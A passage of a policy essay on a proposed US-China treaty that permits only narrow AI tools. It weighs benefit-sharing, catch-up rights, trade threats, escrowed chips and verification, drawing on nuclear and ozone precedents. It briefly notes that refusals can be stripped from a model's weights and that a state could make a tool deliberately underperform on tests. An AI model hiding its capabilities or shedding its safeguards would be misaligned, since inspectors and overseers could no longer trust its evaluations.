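A promise to use shared chips only for narrow tools would have the same weakness as India's. A government could train a general agent and call it an industrial planning tool. The sharing agreement would need to specify what users may run on the chips and let inspectors check what they actually run.

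### Does civilian nuclear help spread the bomb?

Matthew Fuhrmann, who also studied nuclear latency, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and eventually to get the bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. In his view, no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

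In 2014 the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received technical aid from the IAEA on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling used fuel. Their study is particularly relevant to a tool-only treaty because the agency that gives this aid also inspects for cheating.

These findings may partly reflect which states get the aid. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) found that suppliers give nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons. If suppliers favour states that share an enemy with them, they may be helping states that already had a motive to build weapons. Statistical controls for security threats can reduce this problem but not remove it.

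Scholars also disagree about which kinds of help are dangerous. Matthew Kroenig was one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). His own research links the spread of weapons to sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs and technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. If that is the main danger, suppliers can share a lot of technology as long as they withhold a few critical items.

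In a 2017 study, Miller examined a narrower question, whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek the bomb. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. Those with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme in 0.51% of years, compared with 0.20% for the others. But the higher figure is based on only about four weapons programmes. Countries with power stations also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build.

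After Miller controlled for income and industry, a nuclear energy programme multiplied the odds of seeking a bomb by 1.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. When he counted only operating reactors, countries with reactors were slightly less likely to start weapons programmes, at 0.17% a year compared with 0.25% for countries without them.

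Miller also found little sign that nuclear energy programmes helped countries finish a bomb. Of the states that sought one after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, and the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an energy programme makes a weapons programme much more likely.

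### Why a nuclear industry may restrain its owner

One of Miller's two explanations for his result is that a nuclear energy programme attracts attention. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme in about 15% of cases if the country had an energy programme, and in about 52% if it had none. Assessments of countries with energy programmes were no more accurate overall, because they overestimated the weapons programme much more often. Those countries were also over three times as likely as the others to face American sanctions in a given year.

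Even with this extra scrutiny, inspectors who closely watched shared AI data centres could miss a project that used none of them. Similarly, in 1983 the CIA thought an Iraqi bomb would depend heavily on another country supplying a large reactor, but Iraq went on to develop uranium enrichment without one.

Miller's other explanation is that a country with nuclear power stations has more to lose by seeking weapons. Most reactors need enriched uranium, and when he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. In 1977 the United States pressured Taiwan over its nuclear work. Most officials at a meeting on how to respond favoured giving in, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States made a similar threat to South Korea, and Canada threatened to withhold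 reactors. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

Taiwan and South Korea also relied on American military protection, so the fuel was only part of the pressure. Miller calls these easy cases for his argument because friendly states are more likely to give way. The threat worked less well elsewhere. American sanctions on South Africa were partly a response to apartheid, so its leaders did not expect the sanctions to be lifted if they ended the weapons programme. The United States waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. A threat to withdraw technology works only if the lagging state believes its supply depends on whether it complies.

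Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right because they studied different kinds of help. Many of Fuhrmann's agreements covered research and training, which give a country lasting skills. More than twenty of the countries that signed agreements on nuclear power never started building a power station. Losing such help would do a country little harm compared with losing the fuel for half its electricity. CIRUS, which made the plutonium for India's nuclear test, was a research reactor, and Miller left such reactors out of his definition of an energy programme.

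For AI, this favours services over training and equipment. A government whose hospitals used a foreign diagnostic program every day could lose access to it by defecting, but it would keep the skills its engineers had gained from a course in training large models.

Suppliers can also demand more in return for access. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes American agreements that provided nuclear cooperation to the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan in return for a promise not to make nuclear fuel, a condition supporters call the "gold standard". Miller advises against always insisting on it, because buyers can go to a less demanding supplier, such as Russia. An AI leader would have the same problem if it attached strict conditions to its tools while Chinese companies gave away similar tools. To avoid this, the United States and China would have to agree on conditions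 for third countries, as the nuclear suppliers did.

### Why the ozone bargain was easier

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of paying lagging states to accept a ban. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay the controls by ten years.

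China and India still stayed out, because they expected to need millions of refrigerators and did not want to pay for expensive substitutes. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out more expensive. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol, and the fund has spent billions of dollars.

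The ozone fund paid for technology that replaced the banned chemicals. A factory that had switched to a substitute had little use for CFCs, and the new equipment did not help anyone make them secretly. A state that receives AI chips for narrow tools, however, can also use them to train a banned agent. Finished medicines or narrow AI services come closer to what the ozone fund provided.

A grace period would be harder to copy, because letting a lagging state lawfully build general agents for ten years would defeat the purpose of the treaty. The ten-year grace period for CFCs did limited damage because it went to countries that used few of them.

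The ozone bargain did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. Anyone can measure CFCs in the air, and a few years of illegal production cannot give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals. A treaty on AI agents would lack both safeguards.

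### What the AI proposals offer

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares international security agreements, notes that these agreements often attract members by sharing benefits and that many international bodies cannot enforce rules directly. An AI treaty would probably depend on national governments and companies to provide the benefits and withdraw them from violators.

Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI conditional on safety commitments, as in the Atoms for Peace bargain. They also argue that sharing could make racing less attractive, since a state that expects a decent share of the benefits loses less by letting a rival stay ahead. Existing programmes are far too small to have that effect. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the American export credit bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. In 2024 the United States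 announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues to use trade as the inducement. An international AI organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, few other countries could afford to lose that trade by staying out. The paper also cites research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

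Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies similar reasoning to chips. Under this proposal, states without certified regulation of advanced AI could not import the most advanced chips.

MIRI's proposed agreement would give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips, and members could refuse to import their AI services. A state that withdrew would lose access to the coalition's clusters and have twelve months to help disable its own large chip clusters and any other assets it could use to build superintelligence.

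These inducements would appeal most to states that could not build a general agent anyway. A country with few chips gains a lot from joining a large computing club. China would gain less, because it would help found the club and supply some of its machines. Trade restrictions would also have little effect on China if it was inside the certified group, so the main attraction would have to be better access to American technology.

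### Could sharing make a breakout easier?

Chips pose the clearest risk, and MIRI's proposal deals with it most directly. Members would have to keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities, and it would be illegal to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a breakout could still be quick if the chips continue to exist. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter warning time because people could keep using current AI.

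The treaty could reduce the risk further by letting lagging states use supervised chips in a third country instead of receiving their own. A government that broke the rules would then lose access before it could finish a large training run, if the host country cooperated and the supervisors noticed in time. Lagging states would like this arrangement less, though, because they could not be sure of keeping access in a crisis.

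Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with narrow applications for health, farming and public services, which raise fewer security concerns than general systems. This fits a tool-only treaty well. But a program that designs medicines may also help design poisons, so even a tool that doesn't help build an AI agent may need restrictions.

Dennis and colleagues also warn, citing the model by Stafford and colleagues, that sharing technology could tempt a state that is far behind to race by bringing it closer to the leaders. The effect would be strongest for countries just behind China, which today have little hope of building a leading AI model. Large numbers of chips and trained engineers would improve their chances, while shared medicines or farming advice would make little difference.

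### What if the leader stops sharing?

A promise to share becomes harder to keep as the technology becomes more valuable. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit, then moved to drop the cap to attract investment. Governments have a poor record too. According to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023.

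Nuclear suppliers have also changed their terms after making a deal. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for decades. In 1978 it passed a law that required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s, and France took over the supply. The United States had good reasons for the new rule after India's nuclear test, but India had built the station on the understanding that fuel would keep coming.

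Dennis and colleagues recognise the danger that a leader will break its promise to share, and call for ways to hold it to account, but do not settle on one. Trager's plan partly addresses this danger by having an international organisation decide which states qualify. The United States could still restrict trade with a certified China, but only by breaking the system's rules. MIRI's post covers what happens to a member that builds superintelligence or withdraws in much more detail than what happens to a leader that stops sharing.

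A reserve could also help. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot buy reactor fuel because of a political or other disruption. The stock is only enough to fill one large reactor, so it can help during a temporary disruption but cannot replace the market. A neutral body could similarly hold the weights of important narrow tools and release them if the leader cut off a state that inspectors had found compliant. The leader would give up some leverage, but most such tools would contribute little to a secret project to build AI agents.

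### Could dependence make the laggard more afraid?

The leading state can deter cheating by threatening to cut off access, but it could also make that threat for other reasons. Suppose Chinese hospitals and power grids relied on American AI services. Washington could threaten to cut off those services in a dispute over Taiwan, and Beijing would know this when it signed the treaty. The threat would become more powerful as the services became more useful.

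Iran's experience with nuclear fuel shows how a sharing arrangement can fail. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment company, and expected to receive part of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and its partners fell out, and it never got the fuel. Iranian officials have since used the episode to argue that their country needs its own enrichment plants. They may also have wanted the plants for other reasons, but the broken arrangement gave them a plausible excuse.

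Some states avoid this kind of dependence from the start. Miller describes how French officials chose reactors that could make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies. China is taking a similar approach to chips by supporting Huawei. Under a treaty, it might accept American chips and keep funding its own. That would protect it if the American supply were cut off, which would weaken the threat meant to keep it compliant.

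Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can become coercion. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer it back in return for concessions. Chinese officials could easily see an offer to relax chip controls this way, since the United States imposed the controls. They might still accept, because access to the chips would be valuable whatever they thought of the motive. But they would probably want the chips delivered before China gave up anything it could not quickly rebuild.

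Shared control would reduce the fear more than larger gifts from one country, because members would depend on a body they helped to run instead of on a single rival. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that could buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack access. The paper suggests, more tentatively, that an ambitious and well-governed version could reduce instability between competing states. Under a tool-only treaty, the body could build only narrow tools and keep its computers in several countries.

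Such a body would probably suit middle-sized countries better than the United States or China. Each of these two would worry about giving the other useful technology, and either could paralyse the body by withholding money or chips. A less ambitious option would be for them to trade things they need, such as American cloud computing for Chinese industrial robots and their software. Either side would then lose something by cutting off the other. This would work only if the losses were similar in size, and China would probably insist on having enough computing power of its own to survive without the American supply.

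## Could catch-up rights, threats or restraint keep them in?

Letting the laggard catch up would probably do more to keep it in a tool-only treaty than threatening it or promising to leave it alone, but the leader might refuse because it would lose its advantage. Threats require less sacrifice as long as nobody has to carry them out, though they can persuade a laggard that it needs an AI agent for protection. Promises of restraint are also easy to make, but a laggard has little reason to believe them unless the leader would lose something by breaking them.

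### A ceiling both states can reach

A shared ceiling on permitted tools would make the leader wait for the laggard to catch up. If the laggard is six months behind and keeps up its pace, the wait is six months. The two states could then raise the ceiling in steps. The leader's citizens would get some new medicines half a year late, a real but not enormous harm.

The wait would be longer for tools that need a lot of compute, because China has fewer chips. Even if both countries had equally good tools, China could run fewer copies of them. Adjusted for performance, Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's, so its chips could run about 26 copies of a program for every copy on Huawei's.

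In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2025) propose giving both countries equal tools and computing power by having their governments jointly fund the world's best AI lab. The lab would train one base model, adapt it for each country, and split the compute for running it roughly equally. If the split covered all the AI chips that Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026, each country would get the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, nearly fourteen times Huawei's output. Goldstein and Salib had general models in mind, and they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because countries would lose the civilian benefits. A joint lab that built only narrow tools would keep some of those benefits and comply with the treaty.

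Who can change the training limits also matters. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's changes to the limits, although the body's director can change key limits alone for up to thirty days in an emergency. The veto would let China stop the limits from rising whenever American companies were ready. It would also let the United States block an increase that mainly helped China, such as permission to train systems that American companies already had.

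In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that governments negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and slow or pause certain kinds of development when those signs appeared. The leader would normally reach them first, so it would slow down while the laggard carried on. But one of the suggested signs is an unusual jump in computing power, which a laggard could set off by receiving a large shipment of chips.

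### Later deadlines for the laggard

A treaty could ban agents for everyone from the first day but give lagging states more time before limits on their tools took effect. The Washington naval treaty similarly let France and Italy start replacing their battleships in 1927, several years before the United States and Japan. Neither country started until the 1930s, so the concession did the other members little harm.

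Ending the exemption on a fixed date is simple, but a laggard that improved faster than expected could lawfully overtake the leader before then. The treaty could instead end the exemption once tests showed that the gap had closed. The laggard would then have a reason to do badly on the tests, and inspectors would struggle to tell a weak tool from a strong one that its owner was holding back. China would also have to admit that it was behind, which its commerce ministry avoided doing in July 2026.

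### Why the leader might refuse

A laggard would most want limits on the tools that threaten its survival, such as software for finding its submarines or disabling its missile command. The leader's armed forces would be especially reluctant to give up those tools. There is some precedent for such restraint. Patell and Guest point out that the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win a nuclear war.

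American chip policy has aimed to keep a lead rather than allow parity. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the Trump administration reportedly planned to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". Belfield thinks export controls have enough bipartisan support to continue for the foreseeable future, but proposes a chip agreement that would let China earn looser controls by giving verifiable assurances.

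Many American analysts distrust any such exchange. Singer (2026) argues that the United States should reject "chips for safety" deals. The United States sent technical experts to the first official US-China talks on AI, in 2024, to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. The American think tank NIPP expects agreements with China to disadvantage the United States more than China, because it thinks Beijing takes the benefits of trade agreements and avoids the obligations.

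The United States has also made concessions on chips for little in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Trump won a trade truce in October 2025 without offering chips, then agreed to sell them about six weeks later, apparently getting nothing for them. The leader can't use a concession it has already made to secure compliance with a treaty.

### The threat to throttle trade

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow AI on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If they are right about China, it would refuse to sign a tool-only treaty that locked in the American lead, so the treaty would fail before anyone could defect from it.

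They may overstate China's unwillingness to come second. For decades China had only a few hundred nuclear warheads while the United States had thousands, because Chinese leaders thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. China has been expanding its arsenal since about 2020, but the example suggests that a state can accept second place for a long time if it feels safe.

Whether the threat would work depends on which country needs the trade more. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who showed in 1945 how a large state can turn a smaller partner's dependence into political power. But China is a large partner, and Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's admission that it had "cornered the market" for rare earths, metals that many electronic and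 military products need. The article also describes Washington scaling back its own threats.

Carrying out the threat would be expensive. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Restricting only some trade would cost less but put less pressure on Beijing.

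The threat might also weaken over time. The two countries extended their trade truce in September 2026 (Goddard, *Washington and Beijing Extend Trade Truce*, 2026). Political Wire's *China's Truce with Trump Buys It Valuable Time* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the truce gives China time to become less vulnerable to American economic pressure. Withholding chips is already a weak threat by itself, because China cannot lose access to chips it is not allowed to buy. An expert comment in Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

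### Sanctions and force in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft sets out penalties in advance. A state has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If the executive council confirms the violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. Members with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may also restrict trade, freeze assets, impose visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council.

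Members may launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the project, but they must try other methods first unless there is an emergency. They must also explain their reasons publicly, minimise harm to others and end the attack once the project stops. The council reviews whether each attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

These rules would work better against small states than against China or the United States. Those two countries would initially be the only members of the council, which governs by unanimous consent, so each could presumably block a finding against itself. Each also has a veto in the UN Security Council. The only enforcement left would be for one nuclear power to attack the other's data centres, which could start a war. The draft also reserves force for attempts at superintelligence, so a threat to bomb a site that was building an agent about as capable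 as a good engineer would be hard to believe.

An automatic penalty could get around the veto. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and the sanctions came back despite Russian and Chinese objections. But AI inspectors could well make mistakes, and an automatic rule leaves less room to correct them.

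### When threats confirm the laggard's fears

A threat deters cheating only if the laggard expects the leader not to pressure it when it complies. The United States, however, tightened its chip controls in November 2026 without offering to lift them in return for limits on AI.

The earlier example with inspectors shows how a threat could backfire. Suppose the leader raises the penalty for a state caught cheating from 0.2 to 0.6. Inspectors catch only half the cheats, so the expected penalty rises by 0.2. If the laggard also concludes that the leader will use the same threat in a dispute over Taiwan, staying in the treaty becomes worth less to it. If that loss exceeds 0.2, the threat makes cheating more attractive.

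Some people in Beijing already think arms control weakens the weaker side. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in which its American author reminded a Chinese counterpart how slowly Washington and Moscow had learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons after coming close to war over Cuba in 1962. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

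A laggard can also make threats. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, so it would sabotage the American project, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If China believed it could stop an American breakout this way, it would have less need to build an agent as insurance. But it would have to discover the breakout in time, and the United States might not back down.

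### How a leader could show restraint

Patell and Guest look for ways to make an American promise of restraint believable. An aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one, so rivals need evidence that an aggressive government could not fake without giving up too much.

Suppose the leader would lose 5 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 10 by dominating its rival. A restrained leader would spend up to 5 that it could never recover to show goodwill and avoid the war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 15, because it would avoid the war and then gain 10 from domination, so the spending doesn't show which kind of leader the rival faces. A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its word works better, but it must be at least 10 to stop an aggressive one. American voters are unlikely to punish a president that severely for breaking a promise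 to China.

Patell and Guest's more promising idea is escrow, in which the leader leaves something valuable with a third party and forfeits it by breaking its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the United States could keep using the chips. But the chips might be worth little compared with what an aggressive leader could gain, and the leader might try to take them back by force.

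They also suggest weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would need software that neither side could fool, and the leader would have to put the same limits on much of its arsenal. A missile that switches off when it enters certain territory is easier to build, because it only has to track its own location.

Other measures could start sooner. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. A later government could reverse all of these measures. Congress has also failed to pass several bills to strengthen its war powers, including ones introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023.

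### What a rival still could not check

A rival would be fully reassured only if it believed that the leader's known AI systems could not or would not help to attack it, and that the leader had no secret ones. Methods for checking the known systems are still immature. Even if a model refused to design weapons during an inspection, anyone with its weights could easily remove the refusals afterwards. The model could also help build a successor without them. To find secret systems, inspectors would have to track large amounts of compute throughout the United States.

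A tool-only treaty would make part of this easier, because the leader would have promised not to build the most threatening systems and inspectors would already be tracking chips. But inspecting the tools would not reveal everything the leader had invented with them. A program for designing new materials could contribute to a weapon that worked without AI, and the leader would probably keep that weapon secret.

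Partial reassurance may still be enough. Suppose China thinks domination by the United States would be ten times as bad as a conflict now. Under the payoffs in Patell and Guest's model, it would attack if it put the chance of domination above 10%. In the earlier example, domination required three steps, each with a 50% chance, so its overall chance was 12.5%. If American restraint cut the chance of the last step, the decision to destroy others, from 50% to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, below the 10% threshold. The same reasoning applies to building a banned agent as insurance, but China would need more reassurance to refrain from that because it would be less harmful to China than a war.

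### Which would work best?

The table gives rough judgements for a treaty between the United States and China.

| | Would China believe it? | Cost to the United States | Effect on China's reasons to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up rights | Yes, once the gap starts to close | High, because it loses its lead in the capped tools | Reduces the fear of lock-in |
| Trade penalties | Probably, if they are modest and automatic | Low unless it has to impose them | Makes getting caught more expensive, but may increase fear |
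| Military force | Hardly | Possibly a nuclear war | May make an agent look necessary for defence |
| Promises of restraint | Only a little | Low | Slightly reduces the fear of attack |
| Chips held abroad | Partly | Moderate | Reduces the fear of attack but does not close the gap |

The best choice also depends on why the laggard wants an agent. If it is afraid, catch-up rights and restraint could remove much of its reason to cheat. A government that wants to overturn the balance of power, as Seeckt did in Germany, would accept the same concessions and use them to grow stronger. Only a good chance of being caught and punished would deter it.

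The leader may not know whether a lagging state is frightened or ambitious, so it should make concessions in stages. It could relax its chip controls a little after each year of clean inspections and restore them automatically after a violation. A frightened state would become safer every year, while an ambitious one would have to comply for years before it received enough chips to change the balance of power.
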